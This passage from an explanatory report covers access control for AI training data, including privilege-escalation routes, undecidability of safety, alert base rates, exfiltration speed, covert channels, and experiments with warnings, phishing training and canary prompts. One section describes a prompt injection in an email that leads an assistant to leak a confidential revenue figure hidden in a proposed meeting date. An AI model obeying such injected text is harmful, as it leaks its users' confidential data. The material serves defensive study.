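They also recommended starting from no access and adding permissions, rather than from full access and adding bans. A mistake in a permission usually locks out somebody who then complains, but nobody complains when a mistake in a ban lets somebody in. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, found a case of this at a large financial institution. Someone had apparently copied a policy from one cloud account to another without changing the account identifiers, so a ban in the policy had no effect in the new account.

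### Reaching data through a role and a password

For example, a matrix might have three identities: an engineer, a maintainer role she can take on when she is on call, and a backup service account that copies data every night.

| Identity | Training charts | Settings folder | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | read | | |
| Maintainer role | read | read | |
| Backup account | | | read |

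According to her row, the engineer can read only the charts. But the settings folder contains the backup account's password, because a colleague put it there to get a job running. She can take on the role, find the password, log in as the backup account and read the preference data.

Software can work out the engineer's reach in rounds. It starts with a list containing only the engineer. In each round, it adds every identity that an identity on the list can act as, either through a role or through a credential it can read. In this example, the first round adds the maintainer role, the second adds the backup account, and the third adds nothing, so the software stops. The engineer's reach is everything that any of the three identities on the list can read. The procedure always finishes because the number of identities is finite.

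It also takes little computation. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) estimates that checking 1,000 users takes about a billion operations with attribute-based rules, and about 10,000 with a more compact representation. An ordinary laptop can do even a billion simple operations in seconds. Getting complete data is harder, since the matrix has no entry for a password stored in a folder.

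This is why a company has to keep rechecking who can reach its data. Suppose the colleague pasted the password into the folder on Tuesday. Everyone with the maintainer role can now reach the preference data, but every cell in the matrix is the same as on Monday, so an access review that compares the two days' permissions will find no difference. To find the new route, the software has to search files for credentials and recalculate everyone's reach whenever a role, a job or a file changes. If it runs only once a month, a new route stays open for about two weeks on average before it is detected.

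Even frequent permission checks can miss patterns if each check looks at only one moment. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied how the permissions of service accounts and similar identities changed over time in a large organisation's Microsoft cloud. Some identities repeatedly returned to the same states, which revealed lasting patterns of accounts gaining power that no single snapshot showed. For example, a check at noon would miss a permission that an account gains every midnight and loses by morning.

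Shevrin and Margalit built software that looks for series of permitted operations in Amazon's cloud that lead from a stolen login to a target. In one of their examples, an administrator cannot change her own role or read a restricted folder, but she can create a new role with the power to remove the restriction.

The institution's security staff ran 141 searches on about 100 cloud accounts not yet in live use, and 99 of the searches found at least one route. About 60% of the routes had a single step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Shevrin and Margalit estimated that roughly half of the findings needed fixing. Changing one policy was usually enough to close most of the routes to a target. In the engineer's case, replacing the backup account's password and keeping the new one out of the folder would close the route for every maintainer.

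The other 42 searches don't prove that their targets were safe, because the software looked only for routes of up to ten steps and could use only the moves the researchers had described.

### Why no program can certify every system

Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to find out whether a user could ever get access to a certain file. Someone has to check whether the user has access now, then whether the user can change who has access, then whether the user can change who can make that change, and so on. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made this question precise and proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

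Their model consists of an access matrix and a set of commands. Each command checks that certain permissions are present and then changes the matrix by adding or deleting permissions, identities or files. For example, a command might allow Sam to let Joe read a file if Sam owns it. A starting matrix is "safe" for a given permission if no sequence of commands can put that permission in a cell that didn't already have it.

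The proof uses an access matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes an identity, and the symbol in the cell becomes a permission that the identity holds over itself. Each identity owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Each step of the machine becomes a command. A particular permission leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can predict whether every machine will reach that state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every matrix and set of commands.

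Harrison and colleagues pointed out that someone might still prove a particular system safe, and that algorithms exist for restricted kinds of system. One kind allows each command to make only a single change, which is too limited for practical use because a command can't both create a file and make its creator the owner. If nobody can create new identities or files, an algorithm can always decide whether the system is safe, but it may take impractically long. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a security textbook, mentions that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

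In the general case, safety remains undecidable even if commands can only add to the matrix, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about single-change systems, and offered corrections.

An owner can always give access away, so almost any useful system would fail to meet this definition of safety unless the tester first removed trusted people from the matrix. A favourable result therefore assumes that those people stay honest and that nobody steals their logins. For a training-data store, the trusted people would include the administrators, whose accounts are probably the most attractive to a thief.

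Checking a fixed set of permissions is much easier than predicting how they might change. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) calls such checks routine and lists tools for them. Amazon's Zelkova translates cloud policies into logical formulas to determine whether one policy allows more than another, and Quacky counts the requests a policy permits. To the extent that its records are complete, a company can therefore find out what the engineer can reach today, but it may have no way to find out everything she could ever reach. It can respond by repeating the check after every change and letting fewer people create roles or grant permissions.

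### How the number of accounts affects the risk

Reducing the number of accounts with access to a dataset lowers the chance that a thief compromises at least one of them. Suppose each account has a probability *p* of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. All *n* accounts then stay safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each account independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one compromise that year is about 87% with 400 accounts and about 18% with 40.

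The chance of at least one compromised account in a year doesn't fall in proportion to the number of accounts with access. Cutting that number from 400 to 200 lowers the chance only from 87% to 63%, and a large developer that cut it from 4,000 to 2,000 would still face a chance above 99.9%. The expected number of compromised accounts at the large developer would halve, from 20 a year to 10, which matters if each one gives a thief another chance to copy something before the security team reacts.

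The number *n* has to include every account that can reach the data. A developer that cuts the list of permitted readers from 400 to 40 gains little if the other 360 people can still take on the maintainer role and find the password.

Equal risk is the less realistic of the two assumptions. Suppose instead that 40 of the 400 accounts each have a 4% chance of compromise, perhaps because their owners are well-known administrators, and the other 360 each have about a 0.11% chance. The average is still 0.5%, and the chance of at least one compromise among all 400 is still about 87%. Keeping only 40 of the low-risk accounts lowers that chance to about 4%, but keeping only the 40 high-risk accounts lowers it to just 80%. Essential personnel may well be in the high-risk group, since thieves have more reason to target people with useful access.

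Thieves may also shift their efforts to the people who still have access. If the risk to each of the remaining 40 accounts doubles to 1%, the chance that at least one is compromised is 33% instead of 18%. The risk per account would have to rise about tenfold, to 5%, to cancel out the benefit of having fewer accounts. Such an increase seems unlikely if thieves send the same fake login page to everyone, but less unlikely if a foreign intelligence service wants this particular dataset.

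Accounts are not compromised independently when one event exposes many of them, such as a break-in at the company's login service. If an event like that has a 5% chance of happening each year and exposes every account, the chance of a compromise with 40 accounts rises from 18% to 22%. A dataset with a single reader would still face that 5% risk. If accounts could only be compromised all at once, the number of accounts would not affect the chance of a compromise. Cutting access therefore helps most against thefts of individual logins, and a developer has to address shared weaknesses separately.

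The same arithmetic suggests that separation of privilege helps more when the group is small. If opening the dataset requires any two accounts, a thief needs at least two compromised accounts in the year. With independent risks of 0.5% per account, the chance of at least two being compromised is about 59% among 400 accounts and 1.7% among 40. These figures somewhat overstate the risk, because the thief would need to control both accounts at the same time. But they also leave out approvers who agree to every request, which in effect lets a thief open the dataset with one compromised account.

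### Why most alerts are false

Because misuse is rare, even accurate monitoring produces mostly false alerts. Suppose staff and programs access a training-data store in 100,000 sessions a month, 10 of them malicious, and a monitoring system flags 90% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the others. It would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alerts would be true. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours a month.

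Catching more of the malicious sessions would barely raise the share of alerts that are true. Even if the system caught all 10, only 1% of its alerts would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise the share to about 8%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through this problem for a small computer installation. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real. He found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar places suggested that most would lose faith in a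 device long before 98% of its alarms were false, probably by the time half were.

Restricting access can increase the share of alerts that are true. If the developer cuts the store's traffic to 5,000 sessions a month and the same 10 are malicious, the system raises 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. About 15% of alerts are now true, and reading them all takes about ten hours.

This gain depends on malicious sessions staying at 10 while benign ones fall. With *m* malicious sessions, *b* benign ones, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of true alerts is *dm* / (*dm* + *fb*). If *m* and *b* both fall to a twentieth, the share stays at its original level, below 1%. The system would then average 0.45 true alerts and 50 false ones a month. The team would still have far fewer alerts to read, and the company would have less misuse.

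Which case applies depends on who is misusing the data. A determined thief who loses one account will probably look for another, so malicious sessions may stay near 10 for a while. If the misuse comes from employees who read conversations out of curiosity, both kinds of session fall together, provided the people who lose access were as likely to snoop as those who keep it.

Removing unused standing access leaves a thief fewer accounts to exploit, but it doesn't reduce false alerts, because those come from ordinary sessions and unused access produces none. If thieves had been using some of the dormant accounts, removing that access would lower the share of alerts that are true, even though the company would be safer. That share is therefore a poor measure of whether a restriction worked.

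All these figures depend on what counts as one event. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event and acknowledged that someone using a stolen identity might leave many more traces. A system that judges a person's whole week makes fewer decisions and has more evidence for each, so a 1% false-alarm rate per week produces far fewer false alarms than 1% per session.

Requiring two alerts before anyone investigates is another way to use more evidence. If two detectors with the same error rates had independent errors, they would both flag 8 of the 10 malicious sessions and 10 of the harmless ones, and nearly half of the joint alerts would be true. In practice, an engineer with an odd but innocent habit would probably set off both. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, a related approach to responding to signals without acting on every one.

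Canary tokens avoid most of the problem because they rarely raise a false alarm. Suppose a planted password catches only 3 of the 10 malicious sessions, but only one harmless session in 100,000 sets it off. Three out of four alerts would then be correct. The developer would still need another way to catch the other seven malicious sessions.

### How much a thief can copy before anyone reacts

An alert prevents a theft only if someone acts on it before the copying finishes. Over a connection of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second, copying 4 terabytes of filtered text takes 3.7 days, while copying 2 gigabytes of expert-written training tasks takes two minutes and 40 seconds.

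If the security team takes four hours to read an alert and cut the connection, the thief gets 180 gigabytes in the meantime, which is less than 5% of the text but 90 times the size of the task collection. Even a five-minute response is too late to save the tasks. Waiting for a second alert makes sense for the text but could be a serious mistake for the tasks.

Lowering the speed limit doesn't easily solve this. To make copying the 2 gigabytes take a full day, the company would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 185 kilobits per second, around three times the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. Even then, a patient thief could take 22 megabytes a day for three months and might never trigger an alert for large transfers. The limit also has to apply to the whole environment, because if every account gets its own 100 megabits per second, a thief with ten accounts can copy the 4 terabytes in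 nine hours. Compressing the data first would make the copying faster still, since text often shrinks to about a third of its size.

Small, valuable datasets therefore need controls that work before copying starts, such as limiting who can read the data, requiring approval and allowing transfers only to a short list of destinations. Fast automatic blocking could also help, but most of the alerts it acted on would be false, and each false alert would interrupt people's work.

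Detecting a theft afterwards is still useful if the company can replace what it lost. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a tactical plan, which an army can redraw once it knows that the enemy has seen it. A developer can similarly write new questions for a leaked benchmark, at some expense, but it can't replace users' private conversations once they leak.

### What happens to data after someone reads it

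Permissions control who can open the original data, but a program with permission to read it may still leak it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program for processing and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data on to the program's owner. A developer faces this confinement problem when it runs a supplier's cleaning tool on users' conversations. Poor cleaning will show in the output, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

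Lampson listed several ways the program could leak data. It could keep the data until its owner next used the program, save the data in a file the owner can open, or send a message. It could also encode information in the bill for its services. Most subtly, it could vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program could read the pattern from the slowdowns. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

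Lampson showed that completely isolating the program would confine it, but he considered this impractical because useful programs rely on other programs. He proposed a more workable rule, that every program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. For covert channels, he suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could limit how much information the channel can carry, which is easier than closing the channel entirely. Egress speed limits rest on similar reasoning and have the same weakness, since a small secret can leak even through a slow channel.

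People create the same problem when they copy data. In a simple example system from Harrison and colleagues, anyone who creates a file owns it and may let others read it. Suppose the engineer has legitimate permission to read the preference data, but without a copy flag, so she can't give her teammates access to the original. She can still copy the data into a new file and let the whole team open that. The column for the original doesn't change. Unless something restricts where she can write, permission to read is in practice permission to share, and the number of people who can open the original is only a minimum for the number who can see its contents.

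Labels that travel with the data can help. Saltzer and Schroeder described a system, ADEPT, that automatically gave each output file the highest classification of any input. The NSA and its partners now recommend a similar rule for the output of AI systems. Such a rule tends to push labels upwards, because one restricted document among a thousand makes the whole result restricted, and people then have to decide by hand which labels to lower. A label also has no effect on a laptop or at a supplier if the software there ignores it.

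### Models tuned on restricted data

Lampson's rules require a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. But the purpose of training a model is to make it retain something from the data. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) examine what this means for companies that tune a language model on their own documents. In *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, they write that tuning without access control "effectively flattens internal data silos".

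In one example, a company fine-tunes a model on personnel files, including pay policies, and lets everyone use it. Bob, who doesn't work in personnel and can't open those files, asks the model about pay and gets an answer based on them. He may mean no harm, and the model can reveal the policy without quoting it word for word. The access log for the files won't show anything unusual, because only the training job opened them.

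Bhatt and colleagues propose that a person may use a tuned model only if they have permission to read every document used to tune it. If the permissions are correct, the model can't reveal anything from those documents that its users couldn't already read. But tuning on more documents can reduce the number of people allowed to use the model. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 documents that everyone may read and 50 that only its ten lawyers may read. The company can tune a model on the 100 shared documents for everyone to use, or on all 150 for only the lawyers.

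The paper treats this choice as a graph problem. Each document and each user is a dot, and a line connects each user to every document they may read. A permissible model corresponds to a biclique, which is a group of documents and a group of users in which every user has a line to every document. Finding the biclique with the most lines is computationally hard, so the researchers use a shortcut. They take each distinct access list in turn, collect every document that all the people on it may read, and add anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft offers an initial version of this in its Copilot Tuning product.

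The biclique with the most lines isn't necessarily the most useful. In the example above, the company-wide model has 100,000 lines and the lawyers' model has 1,500, but the lawyers may have little use for a model trained without legal documents. The researchers suggest giving more weight to important users or documents as a possible extension.

One argument for restricting access is that no weaker defence guarantees that nothing leaks. Removing names doesn't hide a business plan. An output filter can look for card numbers, but it can't detect whether an answer comes from a document the user isn't allowed to open. Differential privacy, a training method that adds carefully measured randomness, gives a mathematical guarantee, but one that weakens for groups of related records. In its basic form, it ensures that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most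 a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε at 0.1, that is about 11%. For a group of *k* records the limit becomes *e*^(*k*ε), so for 100 related records at the same ε it is a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. Training with a much smaller ε would protect the group but make the model less useful.

The case for the strict rule depends on how sensitive the documents are, since a company may reasonably accept a small risk of leakage, as it does with most other controls. AI developers couldn't apply the rule to their public products. The public has no permission to read users' conversations or purchased training tasks, so a chatbot under this rule could learn only from public data. Developers could apply the rule to internal models. For example, if a team tunes a small model on rated conversations to help with debugging, only people allowed to read all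 of those conversations should be able to use the model.

The same principle applies to AI agents that look up documents while they work. Bhatt and colleagues describe a prompt injection hidden in an email that asks an employee for a meeting. The employee's AI assistant follows the injected instructions, looks up a confidential revenue figure of $7 million and proposes meeting on 7 May. The employee checks the reply, sees nothing wrong and sends it. The attacker can then read the figure from the date, much as the program's owner in Lampson's example could read hidden data from the bill. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant use only documents that both the employee and the recipient may read, unless the employee agrees to an exception. Under this rule, an agent in a training-data pipeline would write reports only from data that all of the report's readers may open.

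Permissions also change after training, a problem the researchers leave for future work. If an engineer loses access to one document, the company has to stop her from using every model tuned on it or retrain those models without it. Deleting the document from the store doesn't remove what a model has learned from it.

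## Experiments on monitoring, warnings and decoys

Calculations in the theory of access control depend on figures that can only come from observation, such as how people behave after a system catches them or how often thieves take a decoy. Researchers have measured some of these in hospitals, offices and traffic to chatbots. Tests are most trustworthy when researchers randomly assign who gets a security control, which tends to even out other differences between the groups. Few of the tests below did this, and none took place in a training-data store.

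### A same-night warning to hospital staff

Hospital staff need records quickly, so hospitals often give them access to far more than their own patients' records. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested what happens when a hospital tells staff that it has noticed them snooping.

From January to July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 medical professionals who had each opened, without permission, the record of a patient they weren't treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night. The email said that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 got no email. Later checks confirmed that all the flagged accesses were breaches.

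| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The warning cut the share of repeat offenders by 95%, or one fewer repeat offender for every two or three emails sent. The effect also seems to have lasted for a while. The four warned employees who reoffended did so 20 to 70 days after their first offence. In the unwarned group, 88 of the 326 repeat accesses came within ten days.

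Nearly all repeat accesses were to the record of a patient the employee had already looked up. The centre bans staff from looking up relatives, friends and colleagues without written authorisation, so a nurse who checked her mother's test results every morning would have counted as a repeat offender. The paper doesn't give the staff's motives, but the repeat accesses look more like following one person's case than browsing.

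Only 13 repeat accesses were to a different patient's record, all by unwarned staff. This would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials if 13 different employees made them, but it is no evidence that the email worked if one employee made them all. So the trial gives strong evidence that a warning stops people from going back to the same record, and much weaker evidence that it stops them from opening other patients' records.

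To keep the trial valid, the centre waited until the end to discipline everyone it had caught. The effect therefore came from the email and whatever punishment staff expected. But the delay also meant that staff in the comparison group who snooped for months without hearing anything could reasonably conclude that nobody was checking. In a hospital that normally calls offenders in within a week or two, fewer than 40% might reoffend without the email, so the email would make less difference.

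The paper has other problems. It describes the trial as nonrandomised but also says that the centre randomly selected who got the email, and the registry entry on Veeva's clinical-trials site calls it "a randomized trial". Neither explains how the selection worked. If a privacy officer chose by hand, she might have left out the people she expected to reoffend. The paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, evidently left over from another study. Culbertson co-founded and ran Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in the result. Biased selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 2% versus 40%, so the email probably did work, but someone with no stake in the result should repeat the trial.

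For training data, the closest match is access abuse by curious staff, such as the reviewer who reads her ex-husband's conversations with a chatbot. Sending an email takes almost no effort, but knowing when to send it is harder. The hospital could compare each access with the list of people treating the patient, whereas an AI developer has no such list unless it requires staff to open a ticket for the data they need.

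The trial provides little evidence about deliberate theft. Every employee in it had already opened a record before the email arrived, and a thief may need only one visit. An engineer who copies a collection of training tasks at six in the evening still has the copy when a warning arrives at midnight, and he learns from the warning which of his actions the system flags. A determined snooper can also adapt. Jiang and colleagues counted flagged accesses by the same employee, so a nurse who asked a colleague to look up the record would have appeared to have stopped.

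Warnings may be more useful against someone using a stolen login, a case the trial didn't examine. The email would go to the account's real owner, who would know she hadn't opened the file and could report it. This fails if the thief also controls her mailbox and deletes the message before she sees it.

### Eight months of phishing tests

Phishing means sending a message that poses as legitimate to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious link. It is a common way to steal logins that give access to sensitive data, and most large organisations train staff to recognise it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) measured how much this training helps at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system.

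The experiment ran for eight months in 2023 and covered 19,789 employees, whom the hospital randomly assigned to five groups. Every employee got one simulated phishing email a month. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw training, and each group got a different kind. The training was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. Those who clicked in the fifth group saw only an error message.

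On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. The choice of email mattered far more. A request to update an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a supposed change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently someone had taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

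Part of the explanation is that staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. People who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who had started one and left. But they chose to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Repeatedly completing the page of tips was associated with a higher risk of clicking.

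The results suggest that training people with access to a dataset would do little to protect it from phishing. Suppose 40 people have access, and a thief sends them all an email that fools 10% of its readers. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 98.5%. Training that lowers the rate to 8.3% reduces that chance to about 97%. Even an email as weak as the Outlook one would fool at least one of them about half the time.

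Two-factor login and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site can protect an account even after its owner clicks a phishing link. *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, UC San Diego's summary of the study, recommends both.

Other studies of working employees have mostly had similar results. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested 12,511 people at a financial technology company and concluded that the training was ineffective. Earlier experiments had more favourable results, but many used laboratory volunteers, who spent several minutes on training material that employees close immediately.

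One email had a large effect in the first hospital, while months of training had little effect in the second. The simplest explanation is that people open a neighbour's medical record deliberately but click on a convincing fake by mistake. Knowing that the hospital is watching can deter someone from opening the record, but it doesn't help them recognise a fake. The threat of punishment also differed, since UC San Diego Health assured staff that their results would not affect their employment.

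*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) compared the lesson in phishing training with the reminders and the threat of consequences that come with it. Ho and colleagues report that employees who got only emails warning of consequences did as well as those who got the training. The lesson itself apparently added almost no benefit. A developer with limited staff time should probably use it to tell people promptly about real violations, and rely on hardware keys against phishing.

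### Finding insiders in activity logs

Wrongful accesses were easy for the hospital's system to identify because a rule defined them. An engineer who steals data she is allowed to read breaks no such rule when she opens it, so insider detection looks for unusual behaviour instead. Testing it is difficult because companies rarely know which employees are thieves and rarely share their logs.

Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, tested several kinds of detector on two months of computer records from a real company. The records covered about 5,500 people, who together performed about 5.5 million actions a day. A separate red team, meaning people who play the attacker, inserted invented cases of malicious behaviour into the data, so the researchers running the detectors had not designed the attacks.

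They scored each user-day, which is one person's activity on one day. Their best area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking, was 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen malicious user-day ranked above a randomly chosen innocent one 97.9% of the time. The problem of rare events remains, because 5,500 people working 20 days a month produce 110,000 user-days, and at that score a malicious one would on average have some 2,300 innocent ones ranked above it.

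The top of the list was more useful than this average suggests. In the best case, the 50 most suspicious user-days contained 65 times as many malicious ones as 50 picked at random. If one user-day in a thousand were malicious, the top 50 would include about three malicious ones, and a security team could realistically check all 50.

The great strength of this test is that it used real innocent behaviour, including that of people who work at unusual hours, change jobs or copy large folders for ordinary reasons. But the attacks were based on guesses about what insiders do, and real thieves may behave differently. Results from 2013 are also weak evidence of how well the best current software would do.

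Most later research uses artificial data instead, especially the datasets from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how the team generated them. A program simulates a company whose employees log in, send emails, visit websites and plug in portable drives, and the team adds insiders who follow a script. In one script, an employee who has never worked late starts logging in after hours, copies files to a portable drive, uploads data to WikiLeaks and leaves the company. Anyone can use the data without exposing real people and compare detectors on the same cases.

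High scores on these datasets are a poor guide to performance in a real company, partly because some of them contain an unrealistically high share of malicious employees. One popular version has 70 among 1,000 employees. CERT deliberately included that many so that researchers would have enough cases to study. A later version has five among 4,000.

The simulated innocent employees also do too few unusual things. False alarms come largely from unusual behavior that nobody anticipated, which a simulation's designers therefore can't include. At an AI developer, an engineer might download a hundred times her usual amount of data because a training run failed the night before a deadline. If the simulated staff never do such things, a detector can flag every large download as theft and still get an excellent score.

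The dense version also has only three scripts for insider behaviour, repeated with different employees. Researchers who split the data at random therefore train the detector on some insiders and test it on others who follow the same script. The detector can learn that late logins and WikiLeaks go together, but that won't help it find an insider who photographs her screen.

The choice of measure can also make a detector look better than it is. Only about 7,300 of the 33 million records in the dense version are malicious, so a program that labelled every record harmless would be 99.98% accurate but detect no malicious ones.

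In *Chimera* (2025), Yu, Xie and colleagues had AI agents play the employees of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, with meetings and schedules, and added 15 types of insider attack. They then ran existing detectors on the resulting logs and measured the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the attacks and most of its alerts are correct. The detectors averaged 0.83, compared with 0.99 on the CERT data.

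Much of the near-perfect score therefore came from the CERT data being easy. The agents' logs are also simulated, and detection could be harder still at a real company. A buyer who wants to know how well a detector would work on a training-data store should run it on the store's own logs for a month, have a red team carry out a few thefts, and count the alerts staff had to read to find them.

### Decoys against hired attackers

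Decoys such as canary tokens avoid the need to define normal behaviour, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. In the largest controlled test of decoys, more than 130 professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, attacked a test network over two days. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the attacks in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

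The researchers varied whether the network contained decoy computers and whether they warned the testers attacking it that there might be deception. Decoys combined with a warning had the greatest effect on the testers.

This can help a security team decide whether to tell staff that the data contains canary tokens. The team needs to keep secret which files are fake, but it may not need to hide that fakes exist, and an attacker who distrusts every password he finds has to work more slowly. The experiment can't show whether knowing about the fakes would deter a thief altogether, because the testers had been hired to attack and risked nothing by continuing. An employee considering theft risks losing her job, so she might decide against it.

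Decoys have also caught a real intruder at a software company. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how they revealed the activity of someone who had used a flaw in an automated workflow to obtain some of the company's credentials. This one case shows that decoys can work, but not how often intruders fail to trigger them.

### Two million prompts with bait

Dragos, an industrial security company, ran a much larger field test in 2026, which its research chief HD Moore describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). It tested how inference providers, companies that run AI models for customers, handle prompts. Prompts are similar to the material in a store of users' conversations, so this is the closest of these experiments to the subject of access to training data, although it did not test a training pipeline.

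From July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Each prompt contained its own web links and credentials, including keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded everything anyone did in them. Because Dragos knew which prompt contained each link or credential, it could trace any use to the exact model, route and privacy setting.

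Dragos also mapped where the prompts went. Many customers use a router, a service that passes each request to one of several providers, which may pass it on again. Each request contained an image link that led back to Dragos, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Slightly faulty requests produced error messages that exposed other systems along the route. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

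The bait revealed break-ins at three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each key in a single request. The attackers stole all of them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. Some of the stolen keys had been in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived.

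In the other two break-ins, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider isn't supposed to store the prompt afterwards. The setting doesn't protect a request from somebody who reads it in transit.

Other leaks involved no break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and read the requests they received. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server with them. This is a clear case of access abuse because the sellers were technically entitled to handle the requests.

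A Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. In one case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it in a prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so the person who shared it must have had a stored copy.

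### What a triggered token proves

If someone logs in with a key that existed in only one prompt, the prompt must have leaked somewhere along its route, because such a key is practically impossible to guess and ordinary software would not try it. The evidence is especially strong in the October case, where an attacker obtained every key that Dragos sent in certain windows.

A fetched link is weaker evidence, because security software often opens links to check them. It shows that something read the prompt, but the investigator still has to find out what and why. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese AI developer MiniMax said that, for some of the requests it handled, its monitoring system had extracted links from forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some. The company said that, apart from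 the opened links, it found no sign of prompts reaching third parties in the requests it checked. Even by that account, the system had kept parts of prompts that customers had marked for zero retention.

A decoy that has not been triggered is much harder to interpret. A thief who wants conversation text, or expert-written tasks for training a rival model, has no reason to try a password he finds there. He may also recognise the decoy, or wait before using it. One large American provider fetched a planted link more than two months after a single request (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*), so a check after one month would have found no leak.

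A triggered token is much stronger evidence of theft than an untriggered token is of no theft. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a dataset, and that a thief would trigger the token 30% of the time. If the token isn't triggered, the chance of theft falls only to about 7%. If it is triggered, and innocent causes would trigger it once in 100,000 cases, the chance rises above 99.9%. The 30% and 1-in-100,000 rates are both guesses. Dragos's test can't be used to estimate the first, because nobody knows how many of the two million prompts were stolen by people who never touched the bait, so three break-ins is a minimum.

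There are some reasons to trust the findings, even though Dragos sells security products and did not name the companies. Three providers, Together AI, Phala and Novita, have since published accounts of incidents, though it is unclear whether they are the three that Dragos found. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and begun adapting the test for regular use. It had also withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 model endpoints belonging to those and other providers, in some cases only as a precaution.

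A developer could use the same design on its own suppliers by giving each labelling company a slightly different set of fake conversations, with different keys. If someone used one of the keys, the developer would know which company's copy had leaked. It would detect some thefts this way within hours, early enough to warn the people whose information is in the data or to replace the tasks.

### Restricting access remains untested

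None of these experiments changed who could open the data. The hospital's warned and unwarned staff kept the same access throughout, and Dragos could only watch what happened to prompts after sending them. No published experiment, at an AI developer or elsewhere, seems to have removed access from a randomly chosen group and counted the thefts or misuse that followed. The case for restricting access therefore rests on theory and weaker evidence from observation, even though restriction is probably the most important control for small, valuable datasets.

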